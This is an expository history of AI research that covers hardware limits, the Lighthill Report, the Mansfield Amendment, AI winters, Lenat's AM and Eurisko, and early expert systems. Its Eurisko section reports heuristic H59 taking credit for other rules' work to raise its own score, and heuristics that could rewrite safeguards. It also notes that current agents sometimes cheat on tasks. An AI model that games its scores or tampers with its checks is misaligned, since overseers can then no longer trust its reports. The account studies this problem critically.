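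The economist Robin Hanson thought that Moravec had picked convenient examples. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), he pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because these fields needed fast computers. They worked on problems where they believed the shortage was knowledge, and faster machines might not have helped them much. Hanson also drew the awkward conclusion from Moravec's argument that if computing power sets the pace of progress, a funder should dismiss most of the researchers and give the rest supercomputers.

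Moravec answered with a toy model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations reach human-level AI in year 20. Dismissing seven-eighths of them and giving the rest eight times the computing power would move the date up to year 17. With only ten researchers, the machines would be ready in year 14, but Moravec did not believe that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. He compared discoveries to lottery wins, which depend on having enough tickets. Automated research would remove the shortage of people in this model, but the automated researchers would need some of the same computing power.

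### Ideas and data

Neural networks needed better algorithms and more data as well as faster computers. A 1969 laboratory with a 2012 graphics card would still have lacked backpropagation. AlexNet also used other techniques, including a simpler kind of unit that trained faster and randomly switching units off to keep the network from just memorizing its examples. It also needed 1.2 million labeled pictures. Earlier, IBM's speech researchers had struggled to find enough computer-readable English text until they found 100 million words that the company had transcribed while defending itself in antitrust cases.

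These causes are hard to separate because the hardware and the data arrived almost together. Nvidia released software for general programming on its graphics cards in 2007, and ImageNet appeared in 2009. Both also depended on the same progress in chips, since the data came from the web and digital cameras. Cheap computing helps researchers find tricks, too, because they can try more of them. Hardware was necessary, and it helped to supply the data and the tricks, but the history cannot show that better hardware alone would have been enough for neural networks to succeed after 1986.

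### The hardware lottery

Moravec was concerned with how much computing power researchers had, while Sara Hooker, then at Google, asked which ideas that power suited. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) defines a hardware lottery as a case in which an idea wins because it fits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Such lotteries can delay progress by making good ideas look like failures.

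The contest between perceptrons and symbolic AI fits this description well. Minsky and Papert compared perceptrons with ordinary computers, which carry out one instruction at a time, on problems that those computers handle easily. The comparison was accurate, and it favored symbolic AI, which suited the machines of the day. Neural networks need a great many simple calculations done at once, and for decades nobody sold a cheap machine that was good at this.

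Researchers have some influence over their hardware. Bell Laboratories designed neural network chips around the time of its digit reader, and *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) urges researchers to write algorithms for machines that do not exist yet, partly to give manufacturers a reason to build them. But a small field has little buying power, and neural networks had to wait for graphics processors, which gamers had paid for. The success of neural networks then made it harder for new methods to find suitable hardware. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips tuned for today's leading AI designs may hold back others that would be better in the long run.

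### The people who carried on

A paradigm can look exhausted when it only lacks computing power, and experiments small enough to run on existing computers may not reveal the difference. Automated researchers restricted to the computers of 1969 could have run every available test and still reasonably concluded that symbolic programs worked better. Continued improvement as computers get faster, as happened in chess, is a better sign that a paradigm lacks only computing power. Researchers could not look for this sign in neural networks in the 1960s because nobody could train the larger ones.

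A small number of people who disagreed with the verdict kept the method alive, with little support from the mainstream. The leading AI textbooks of the 1980s, when symbolic methods dominated, hardly mentioned neural networks, and Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* quotes one from 1983 that dismissed them in two sentences. Much of the work took place in psychology and engineering departments, under names such as pattern recognition and machine learning. Hinton left Carnegie Mellon, one of the three leading American centers of AI, for Toronto, partly because he objected to computer scientists' involvement in the "Star Wars" missile defense program. Other groups worked under Yann LeCun in New York, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Lugano, Switzerland.

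Persistence is weak evidence that an idea will work, since people also persist with ideas that never do. Marvin Denicoff, who funded AI projects at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that he had lost count of the researchers who said they would have succeeded with one more year or one more million dollars. In the early 1990s artificial life, the study of simulated evolving creatures, attracted the same kind of excitement as neural networks had a few years before, and then faded. A funder at the time could not reliably tell which of the two would matter.

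Neural network research survived because Hinton and the others could keep working without persuading the rest of the field. They had university posts, students and several sources of money, and for many years their experiments cost little. A company whose researchers are all copies of one model, sharing one pool of chips, would have to create that independence deliberately, by reserving some computing power for ideas that the model rates as unpromising.

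## The government funding cuts of the 1970s

ARPA's money had helped symbolic AI displace neural networks in the 1960s, but in the early 1970s symbolic AI ran into trouble with its sponsors. Britain's main research council published a survey that dismissed the central part of the field, and the US Congress restricted the Defense Department's spending on research with no military purpose. Many histories combine the two events into a "first AI winter". The cuts were narrower than that name suggests, and the limits of AI programs were only part of the cause.

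### A dispute over one laboratory

Britain had two main AI groups, at the universities of Edinburgh and Sussex. Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh was the more important. Edinburgh was pressing for a DEC-10, the American computer that most US AI researchers used, and the Science Research Council would have had to pay for it. Other departments at the university were also hostile to the laboratory. Agar (2020), in *What is science for*, cites the sociologist James Fleck, who attributed this hostility to the AI researchers' publicity, their concentration of talent and the fact that they did far more research than teaching.

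The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked the mathematician Sir James Lighthill for an independent view. Lighthill was famous for his work on fluid flow and said he had no previous acquaintance with AI. He spent 39 working days on the job. The council published his survey in early 1973 with replies from four other scientists, and the collection is now called the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

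Historians disagree about how independent the survey was. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, writes that the council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing Michie's funding. Agar, who worked from Lighthill's correspondence, claims only that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls the steer quite strong and adds that the council seems to have been worried about costs. The published text can't resolve the disagreement because it omits everything Lighthill wrote specifically about British research.

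Agar mainly argues that the council didn't need to steer Lighthill much. Throughout his career, Lighthill believed that the best research stays close to practical problems. He once delayed a major paper on aircraft noise for sixteen months to rewrite it so that engine designers would understand it. He was therefore likely to be skeptical of robots that stacked toy blocks, whether or not the council wanted that answer.

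### Automation, brains and the bridge between them

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories according to its purpose:

- Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people in particular tasks, such as reading printed characters, translating or assembling products.
- Category B, the "bridge", consisted of robots and programs that mimicked human abilities in a small artificial setting, such as a chessboard or a table with colored blocks, without doing useful work.
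- Category C used computers to model the brain and the mind, so that scientists could compare the models with experimental data.

Lighthill found some respectable results in automation and in brain research, though fewer than researchers had hoped. AI work on automation also had to compete with conventional engineering. A British company had used classical control methods to build an automatic landing system for aircraft, and regulators had certified it after demanding a failure rate below one in ten million. AI researchers had nothing comparable. Their best practical program was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. It did well because its programmers had built in a great deal of detailed chemical knowledge.

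Lighthill was harshest about the work meant to connect automation with brain research, which he called the bridge. Robots needed large amounts of computer time to tell apart everyday objects of very different shapes. Chess programs, after 25 years of work, played like experienced club amateurs. He concluded that a general-purpose problem solver seemed "as remote as ever". Because nothing else joined automation to brain research, he took the bridge's failure to mean that AI was not really a single field, and he expected the two useful parts to move into engineering and biology over the next 25 years.

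Lighthill praised at length a program by Terry Winograd of MIT. It held a conversation in ordinary English about blocks on an imaginary table, carrying out possible commands and asking about ambiguous ones. But a large computer and very sophisticated programming were only just enough for a slow conversation about blocks, and Lighthill did not think the method would work for a much wider subject.

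### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill's technical explanation for these disappointments was the combinatorial explosion. The number of ways to combine a set of facts or moves grows far faster than the set itself, so a method that works on a small problem can become useless on a slightly bigger one.

Suppose a robot has ten possible moves at each step and must find a sequence that builds a tower. There are 10 sequences of one move, 100 of two and 1,000 of three. In general, with *b* choices at each step, there are *b*ⁿ sequences of *n* moves. The table shows how long it would take to check them all at a million sequences a second, which is generous for a 1972 computer. The last two columns assume that a rule of thumb lets the program consider only three of the ten moves at each step.

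| Moves | Sequences, ten choices | Time | Sequences, three choices | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 million | 1 second | 729 | under 0.001 seconds |
| 9 | 1 billion | 17 minutes | 19,683 | 0.02 seconds |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 12 days | 531,441 | 0.5 seconds |
| 15 | 1,000 trillion | 32 years | 14.3 million | 14 seconds |

A computer a thousand times faster can search only three moves further in the same time. On the slower computer, a rule of thumb can cut a 15-move search from 32 years to 14 seconds. AI researchers call such rules heuristics, and by 1972 they widely agreed that nothing else worked on problems of this kind. Lighthill saw this as a serious setback for the field's larger ambitions because the heuristics came from people. In a chess program, human experts decided what made a position good, and the computer just looked a few moves ahead very quickly.

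The argument was sound, and theorists soon strengthened it. According to the AI researcher Michael Wooldridge, whom Haigh quotes, when the field took up the new mathematics of computational complexity, nearly all of its key problems turned out to belong to classes with no known method that is fast in every case. With unlimited labor, researchers in 1972 could have written many more heuristics, one subject at a time, but they could not have made exhaustive search practical.

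Lighthill's forecasts were partly right. He thought it unrealistic to expect a general system that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge before the end of the century, and nobody built one. He also wrote that recognizing handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach", but Bell Laboratories' neural networks were reading handwritten checks commercially by 1996. He refused to base any decision on speculation about the years after 2000. That was a reasonable rule for a council with annual budgets, but it gave no weight to research that would take thirty or forty years to produce results.

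### Giving up on turbulence

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, objected in his reply that Lighthill had defined the middle category, B, so that it was bound to look bad. Sutherland said the B should stand for basic research, aimed at discovering the general principles behind intelligent behavior. He doubted that either automation or brain research could flourish without it. McCarthy explains in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the council wanted the survey to help it decide on grant requests. He thought Lighthill's categories missed what most AI researchers were doing.

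Michie complained for years that Lighthill was unqualified and had worked too hastily. Yet Lighthill's map of the field probably came from Michie. In a report for the same council in the mid-1960s, Michie had drawn computing research as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a bridge marked with a question mark in between. Agar finds the two pictures so similar that Lighthill must have taken his from Michie's, directly or indirectly. Fleck also describes Michie as a rather commercial researcher, which Lighthill might have been expected to approve of. Michie helped to launch a university company that sold software for a programming language developed in the department.

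The two sides met in a televised debate at the Royal Institution in London in 1973. McCarthy (1990) recalled pointing out that scientists had studied turbulence in fluids, Lighthill's own subject, for a hundred years without fully understanding it. He recalled Lighthill answering that it was time to give up on turbulence. The answer astonished McCarthy, and he regretted that the BBC cut the exchange, because it could have helped viewers judge how readily Lighthill gave up on a science. Other fluid dynamicists kept studying turbulence and made considerable advances.

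Lighthill made no costed recommendations, but his survey damaged AI's standing in British universities and at the council for almost a decade. Research continued at a lower level until 1982, when the council backed a large new effort on "intelligent knowledge-based systems". In October 1982, Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who had basically agreed with Lighthill in 1973, co-wrote a paper recommending a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Lighthill maintained that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh flourish by sidelining Michie, but Needham's recommendation casts some doubt on that claim.

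### The Mansfield Amendment

American AI research depended on military funding, and by the late 1960s many people in Congress and the universities thought the military had too much influence over academic research. The resulting restriction was named after Senator Mike Mansfield. Sources date it to 1969, 1970 or 1973, partly because there were two versions.

Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (U.S. Congress, 1969), enacted on November 19, 1969, barred the Defense Department from funding any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The ban applied only to money the act authorized for the fiscal year ending in June 1970.

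Less than a year later Congress replaced it with a weaker rule that covered more funding. Section 204 of *Public Law 91-441* (U.S. Congress, 1970), of October 7, 1970, required only that a project have "a potential relationship" to a military function, and let the Secretary of Defense decide whether it had one. The rule applied to money from "this or any other Act". In the next section, Congress declared that the government should spend more on basic research and provide a larger share of that money through the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency.

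Haigh dates the legislation to 1973 and connects it with ARPA's change of name to DARPA, the D standing for Defense. But the restriction goes back to 1969, and The Black Vault's *The Advanced Research Projects Agency, 1958-1974* dates the agency's designation as a Defense Agency to 1972. The dates matter because a 1973 law could have been a response to Lighthill's criticisms, while a 1969 law was too early.

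The strict version of the Mansfield Amendment did less direct damage than its reputation suggests. Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to check how the Pentagon had applied it. GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* found that the Army, Navy and Air Force had disqualified 434 of about 6,600 basic research projects. Only 220 involved money from fiscal year 1970, a total of $8.8 million, or about 2% of the research budget.

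The Pentagon had issued no criteria, and whether a project failed depended heavily on who reviewed it. The Navy's first reviewers rejected five of 200 general physics projects, and their superiors raised that number to 47. An Air Force panel rejected 88 astronomy projects, and a senior official reinstated 73 of them. The Navy also had a category for projects that could pass if someone rewrote the title or the statement of objectives.

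Officials cut these projects for reasons unrelated to scientific quality. They usually said either that the problem was not specifically military, so a civilian agency should deal with it, or that the work was too many steps away from any use. Better results would not have saved a project from either objection. The Navy dropped a 14-year program on preventing tooth decay because most sailors did not stay in the service long enough to benefit, and the Army dropped a pure mathematics project after 15 years.

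The law also provided a justification for cuts that were coming anyway. In Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (1970), an Air Force official said that the service was cutting research because of its budget and had used section 203 mainly to choose what to cut. The official said the projects in doubt under the section were worth far less than the amount the service had to save. The House had already voted in May to drop the rule, after its Armed Services Committee warned that the rule endangered research that would be needed in five to ten years. The same committee was considering whether to deny defense research money to universities that had failed to stop student protests.

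### What changed at ARPA

ARPA disqualified none of its own projects under the law. GAO thought ARPA had been lenient and questioned several of its behavioral science projects, including one that would spend nearly $9.6 million on computer tools for social scientists. ARPA's director told Congress that the law mostly repeated his existing policy. In late 1967 and early 1968, he and his deputy had reviewed every project and tried to turn the agency toward defense. The law added paperwork, since each project now needed a written statement of its military relevance.

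The Mansfield Amendment did not end ARPA's support for AI by cancelling projects; more plausibly, it changed what program managers were willing to propose. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* argues that ARPA shifted its emphasis from basic research to applications, and that this shift persisted after the law was softened. Haigh agrees that DARPA's money came with more conditions. Both accounts are plausible, but the director's testimony suggests that the shift had begun before Congress acted.

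Broken promises also contributed to the cuts. According to Technology's Stories, ARPA began to cut AI funding in the early 1970s because AI's pioneers had not delivered the thinking machines they promised. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1960 that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to take over every human function in organizations. A manager who had to explain a project's military value in writing would find such forecasts harder to defend each year, so the new paperwork and the old promises probably reinforced each other.

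Speech recognition had one of the longest funding gaps. DARPA's speech understanding program ran from 1971 to 1976, and the agency did not fund the subject again until the mid-1980s. Lighthill had written in 1972 that the large sums spent on recognizing ordinary speech were "wholly wasted", because programs worked only with tiny vocabularies such as the ten digits. Research continued, though, because IBM had its own money and a commercial reason to pursue it.

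### Was there a winter?

Haigh thinks the idea of a "first AI winter" comes more from online summaries than from historical research. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM)'s special interest group for AI. It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what should have been the worst of the winter, it had 3,500, which is growth of roughly 23% a year from 1973. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

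Other evidence also suggests that the field kept growing despite the cuts. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in print through the 1970s, according to Google's word counts from a large collection of English texts. Its growth had paused in the mid-1960s, a period most histories call a golden age. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's international conference in 1977, and AI researchers founded a national association in 1979.

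Haigh accepts that the laboratories with big DARPA contracts may have suffered. He suggests that people took these laboratories' experience as the whole field's because their members gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. At the 1977 conference, Simon and his former students gave three of the nine invited papers.

This is good evidence that interest in AI did not collapse, but it is weaker evidence about research, because neither SIGART membership nor printed mentions measure funding or discoveries. Anyone could join SIGART, including students and people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant, so its membership could triple even if the best-equipped AI laboratories were laying people off. Printed mentions include hostile ones, and several books attacking AI appeared in these years. Prestige seems to have moved to other areas of computing. After Simon and Allen Newell shared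 the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, in 1975, no AI researcher won it for 19 years.

The 1970s were not an AI winter if the term means a lasting fall in both funding and interest. Some funders cut back, most clearly in Britain, but the number of people who wanted to work on AI kept rising. It is harder to say whether research itself stalled. The combinatorial explosion was a real obstacle that nobody had overcome, but it had also existed in the 1960s, when funding was plentiful.

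### Why so few sponsors could do so much harm

*Funding a Revolution* (National Research Council, 1999) records that the growth of AI had depended largely on public money, and in the United States mostly on DARPA. ARPA, as the agency was then called, reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, and most of it went to MIT and Stanford. Its managers chose groups they knew, without formal competition or a list of promised results. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, had taught at MIT, funded MIT generously from ARPA, then returned to run the project he had funded.

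This arrangement let a few well-informed people back an unusual idea quickly and wait years for it to work, and ARPA's computing program also produced the beginnings of the internet. But depending on one sponsor is risky. If a sponsor that provides 80% of a field's money halves its support, the field loses 40% of its income, compared with 5% if the field has ten equal sponsors and one halves its support. With ten sponsors, a researcher turned down by one can also apply to the others. In Britain, McCarthy noted, the Science Research Council was the main source of money for university science, so after an unfavorable survey written in 39 days, the researchers had few other places to apply for funding.

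Haigh gives three reasons why AI was vulnerable to funding cuts: it was concentrated in a handful of laboratories, it needed large and expensive computers, and it had produced little that anyone could sell. Machine translation had suffered in the same way after the ALPAC report. Without customers, researchers had to keep persuading the same few officials that a spectacular success was close, which encouraged promises that later counted against them.

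A field with few funders is also vulnerable to events that have nothing to do with it. The Vietnam War, student protests, a tight Air Force budget and ill feeling at one Scottish university all affected who paid for AI, and faster research would not have changed any of them. Congress saw the need for another source of support, and the National Science Foundation's budget request for fiscal 1971 included extra money for good projects that the Pentagon had dropped. But the foundation had played only a small part in AI, and its grants could not quickly replace the sums that ARPA had given its favored laboratories.

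Automated researchers would not have satisfied a senator who objected to the Pentagon's role in universities, or a mathematician who saw no point in building robots for simplified environments. Edinburgh was already struggling to get one computer, so it would also have had little hardware to run them on.

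## AM and Eurisko: early automated researchers that ran dry

In the mid-1970s DARPA funded a project in which a program did the research. Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote AM, which invented mathematical concepts, looked for examples of them and guessed at relationships between them. It went from simple facts about sets to prime numbers in about an hour of computer time, then produced less and less of value. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also rewrite its own methods. It designed the winning fleets in two war game tournaments but found little new in mathematics. Funding cuts and a shortage of researchers had little to do with either outcome, so these programs are the closest historical case to a stall in automated research.

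### From sets to prime numbers

Lenat's (1976) program AM started with 115 concepts, including sets, equality and ways of combining collections. It had no information about numbers or proof. Each concept had about 25 slots, including ones for its definition, examples, generalizations and a numerical rating of its worth. Most of the slots were empty at first.

AM used about 250 heuristics to decide how to fill in the blanks, when to create a new concept and how to rate it. One heuristic was that if a concept has very few examples, a less restrictive version might be more interesting. AM kept possible tasks on a list called the agenda, each with the reasons for doing it and a priority calculated from those reasons. It repeatedly carried out the task with the highest priority, which often added new tasks to the list.

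AM reached prime numbers in five main steps:

1. It looked for pairs of equal objects and found very few, so the rule about rare examples made it loosen the definition of equality. One of the looser versions matched any two collections of the same size.
2. To give all collections of the same size a standard form, it replaced every element with the letter T. A collection of three things became (T T T), and these rows of T's served as the counting numbers.
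3. Combining two rows of T's gave addition. AM arrived at multiplication in four different ways.
4. Running multiplication backward gave the ways of factoring a number, and from these AM defined a number's divisors.
5. A rule about extreme cases made it look for numbers with very few divisors. It found none with zero divisors, only the number 1 with one, and 24 examples with exactly two, which are the primes.

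AM then found that all its examples of numbers with three divisors were squares of primes. It calculated that this was very unlikely to be a coincidence and raised its interest rating for primes from 100 to 600. Later it conjectured that every number above 1 is the product of a unique collection of primes (the fundamental theorem of arithmetic) and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture). It reached both by checking examples and could not try to prove either.

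### Where the output became dull

*Evaluating AM* (1978), a computer file of the thesis chapter on AM's performance, counts about 200 concepts that AM created. Around 130 were reasonable to explore, and about two dozen of those were significant. The other 60 or 70 were "real losers". One checked whether two things were equal and then inserted the answer, true or false, into a third.

AM could also get stuck in a pattern. Composing two operations means feeding the result of one into the other. When AM looked for examples of composition, it composed composition with itself, and then did the same with the result. This produced an operation that took five other operations as inputs and had almost no use. Lenat's log of AM's best run lists 256 tasks, including 21 in a row near the end that AM spent on useless compositions.

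AM also abandoned some good ideas. It defined exponentiation as repeated multiplication, found no obvious properties and dropped it. Without adequate concepts of exponentiation, remainders or "greater than", it could go little further in number theory. Its best original idea was to study numbers with more divisors than any smaller number. Lenat worked out the theory by hand, then learned that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had proposed the same definition in 1915.

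Lenat first blamed AM's decline on a shortage of heuristics. He had written heuristics for sets and other basic concepts, but AM could not write good ones for the concepts it created, so it had to study numbers using rules meant for objects of any kind. Heuristics are hard to write for a subject that nobody has explored because they are, as he put it, "compiled hindsight". The runs ended when the computer ran out of memory, but the results were already getting worse, so more memory would probably have produced mostly poor concepts.

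### Eurisko's fleets

Lenat began planning Eurisko in 1976 to fix this problem. He stored each heuristic in the same form as a mathematical concept, so heuristics could create and modify other heuristics. His paper *EURISKO* (1983) reports results in eight subjects, including chip design, programming and a futuristic naval war game called Traveller.

*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes the 1981 national championship, held in California over the July 4 weekend. Each player had an imaginary budget of a trillion credits to design a fleet, and each ship required some fifty choices, such as the thickness of its armor and the type of engine. Nobody connected with Eurisko had played the game before.

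Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game's rules by hand, along with a starting fleet of 20 large ships. For 1,300 hours of computer time, Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated battles and wrote rules to explain why one design had beaten another. The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small missiles. Most opponents brought about 20 giant ships. In a typical first exchange of fire, Eurisko's side lost 15 ships and the opponent five, which left 81 against 15. After three more exchanges, it was 46 against one.

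The fleet won. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with a very different fleet of fast ships without armor. But Lenat guided the program, going through the results about every 12 hours to remove its bad rules and reward its good ones. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone.

Eurisko mostly found loopholes in the rules. A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, so the ship could fight on as before. Lenat wrote that little of this would apply to real naval design, though he had set out only to win the tournament.

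### How Eurisko slowed

In one run, Eurisko gave the war game its own agenda. The agenda shrank as the program ran out of things to try, and after some days Eurisko merged it back into the general agenda for games.

In mathematics, Eurisko considered about 1,000 new concepts in 500 hours and found 200 of them interesting, including 11 useful heuristics. One was that a program that will reverse an operation even once should usually look for a fast way to do so. None was a powerful new heuristic specific to sets or numbers, the kind AM had lacked. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had already explored these subjects too thoroughly, or that he had organized Eurisko's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

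Eurisko could also change some of its own code. Lisp, the programming language Lenat used, has a quick test of whether two names refer to the same stored object and a slower test of whether two objects have the same contents. Eurisko learned that the quick test could sometimes replace the slow one and made the substitution throughout its code. Most of these changes introduced errors, but a few made the program faster. When it tried to rewrite the code that controlled its overall operation, it always caused bugs.

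By 1987, when Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, reviewed the work at MIT, no generation of "automated super-mathematicians" had followed AM.

### The rule that added its own name

Eurisko rated its heuristics on a scale that went up to 1,000. One of the first it wrote, H59, quickly reached 999. Lenat was excited but could not see what was so good about it. When he monitored H59, he found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture, so it received credit for other rules' work.

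This kind of trick was hard to prevent because Eurisko's heuristics could change any part of its code, including any safeguard that Lenat added. He eventually put a small part of the program where the rest could not modify it. Eurisko also wrote a heuristic to delete all machine-written heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. By luck, that heuristic was one of the first it deleted.

### Short programs in a suitable language

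Lenat later changed his explanation of AM's success and failure, working with John Seely Brown. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), they recall that adding heuristics as another subject for AM to explore had at first seemed straightforward, but Lisp made heuristics much harder to explore than mathematics.

AM stored the definition of each concept as a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. The program for "set of sets" checked that an object and each of its members were sets. If AM replaced "set" with "list" throughout, it got a working definition of "list of lists", which is also a sensible concept. AM made such changes without understanding what they meant. They often worked because Lisp's designers had based it on mathematics, so many useful mathematical ideas take only a line or two of Lisp.

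The method stopped working as the definitions grew, which was another case of combinatorial explosion. There are far more long programs than short ones, and most of them are useless. AM's later definitions ran to half a page. Many heuristics had conditions or actions longer than a page, so when Eurisko altered them in the same way, the results were almost always bad.

To fix this, Lenat divided each heuristic into many small labeled parts, such as what to print at the end. This cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to three, and the old kinds of changes began to produce good heuristics again. But Eurisko had to keep inventing new kinds of parts for new subjects, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

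The results improved after Lenat changed how the heuristics were written, which is good evidence for the new explanation. It is not conclusive, because he made the change gradually over six years while also changing other things. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and why it stopped.

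### How much AM did by itself

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM to illustrate the wider problem of AI researchers building large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure". Lenat had coded many of the heuristics together in large blocks, so even he could not easily measure what each one contributed.

The thesis also overstates AM's independence. Lenat wrote that AM received no help from the user in its best run, but his log of that run shows that the user supplied methods for finding square roots, factors and divisors. AM had already defined these operations but was finding examples slowly, so the help mainly saved time. That still mattered because AM gave each task only a limited amount of time.

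A more serious doubt is whether Lenat had built the discoveries into the heuristics and starting concepts. He knew this risk and tried to leave out any rule that would lead to only one discovery. When he added about 20 geometry concepts, AM found parallel lines and similar triangles by loosening its definitions of equality, as it had done to reach numbers. This suggests the heuristics were fairly general. But Lenat conceded in 1983 that AM's discovery of arithmetic meant little, because he had given AM a type of collection that allows repeated elements and is the natural way to represent sums and products.

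### Cyc

Lenat next tried to give a program much more knowledge. In his new project, Cyc, he set out to write down everyday knowledge about the whole world, whereas expert systems, the commercial AI programs of the 1980s, each covered one narrow specialty. He expected that a program with enough everyday knowledge could learn the rest by reading and could even invent new heuristics, which AM could not do. He estimated that entering an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years.

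The money for Cyc came from the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), an American industrial consortium set up to compete with Japan. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, writes that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC, starting in 1983. These may be totals for the whole consortium, because 400 people working on Cyc until it left MCC in 1994 would have spent over 4,000 person-years on it, twice Lenat's estimate for the entire job.

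Cyc moved to a private company as MCC began to fall apart. It has grown to 30 million rules, but it never became the self-educating system Lenat wanted. Haigh suggests this was partly because nobody could make so much knowledge consistent.

### Knowledge and judgment

Trained models have largely removed the shortage of knowledge. Lenat tried to give AM everyday experience through small simulations, but he took them out because AM could learn from them only what he had foreseen. Today's models learn from far more text than Cyc's staff could have entered, including proofs, programs and accounts of how researchers solved problems. They can also make purposeful changes to long programs, whereas AM depended on definitions short enough for blind changes to work. But their knowledge is still a kind of hindsight, since most of it comes from research that people have already done. AM had so little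 of this hindsight that its failure is weak evidence about how much a system can discover with it.

Knowledge does not give an automated researcher good judgment. AM was designed only to work on whatever rated as most interesting under rules that Lenat had fixed in advance. These ratings were decent, since by the end of a run AM had rated the poor concepts far below the good ones in all but two cases. But AM could not tell an idea with no future from one that needed more work, as its treatment of exponentiation shows. Running a thousand copies of AM would not have helped much, because they would all have used the same standard to rate ideas.

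Eurisko did best where something outside the program tested its ideas. Simulated battles, and later human opponents, tested its fleets. In chip design, the Stanford engineer James Gibbons soon saw that Eurisko was working at too detailed a level, and it produced useful circuits after Lenat's team changed this. AI research has outside tests too, since researchers can train a new model and measure its performance. But a test also limits what a program can find. Lenat pointed out that a discovery program using a simulator built on Newton's physics might rediscover Newton's laws but could never reach Einstein's.

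The problem Lenat found with H59 could be worse in a more capable system, which can find more ways to raise its score without doing the work. Current AI agents sometimes cheat on their tasks. Lenat's solution was to prevent Eurisko from changing some of the code. That can protect a standard from tampering, but if the standard is wrong, someone outside the system still has to notice and change it.

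## Expert systems, Lisp machines and the collapse of the late 1980s

While Lenat was working on Eurisko, companies started to buy AI, mostly expert systems and the tools and computers for building them. Expert systems are programs that apply rules written down from interviews with human specialists. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts typical estimates of commercial investment at about $1 billion a year in 1985. Within a decade, the best-known maker of specialized AI computers was bankrupt, the US military had dropped its flagship AI project, and many researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" in their proposals. Haigh accepts this downturn as a real winter and thinks it lasted two decades.

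### How four rules configure a computer

An expert system stores its knowledge as a list of if-then rules, separate from the program that uses them. This general program, called an inference engine, compares the rules with the facts of a case, applies one that fits, adds the result to the facts and starts again.

Four rules are enough to show the idea. They check a customer's order for a computer:

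1. If the order has a disk drive but no disk controller, add a disk controller.
2. If a controller has no slot and some cabinet has a free slot, put the controller in that slot.
3. If a controller has no slot and no cabinet has a free slot, add an expansion cabinet.
4. If the order has an expansion cabinet but no cable to connect it, add a cable.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive and a computer whose only cabinet is full. At first only rule 1 fits, so the engine adds a controller. The cabinet has no room for it, so rule 3 adds an expansion cabinet. Now rules 2 and 4 both fit, and the engine applies them in either order, putting the controller in the new cabinet and adding a cable to the order. No rule fits any more, so the engine stops. The programmer never specified this sequence. If the customer asks why there is an extra cabinet on the bill, the program can display the rules that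 led to it.

Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford showed that an expert system's engine could be reused. The group removed the medical rules from Mycin, its program for diagnosing blood infections, to make Emycin, an empty "shell" that could hold rules about another subject. Specialists called knowledge engineers interviewed experts, wrote candidate rules, tested them on cases and went back to the experts when the answers were wrong. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, Feigenbaum claimed that a system with a few hundred carefully chosen rules could match a skilled professional.

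*Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) explains that such systems mostly used ready-made tactics rather than first principles, and that their rules often did not specify the limits within which they were valid. If a customer wanted the disk drive as a spare part, the four rules would still add a controller, a cabinet and a cable. AI researchers called this weakness brittleness.

### XCON at Digital Equipment

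The most famous expert system did the same job as the four rules, on a larger scale. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. A typical VAX computer had about 90 components. Employees called technical editors checked each order and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. DEC had tried and failed several times to automate this work with conventional programs.

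In December 1978 John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed to DEC an expert system for configuring orders. McDermott recalls in *The Formative Years* that the DEC manager in charge wanted to believe in it but would not pay for it, so he offered to build a prototype first. The prototype took about three months to build, and its roughly 250 rules were enough to configure simple orders correctly. McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. By the end of September 1979 the system had about 750 rules, so the special cases had required about twice as many rules as the basic task.

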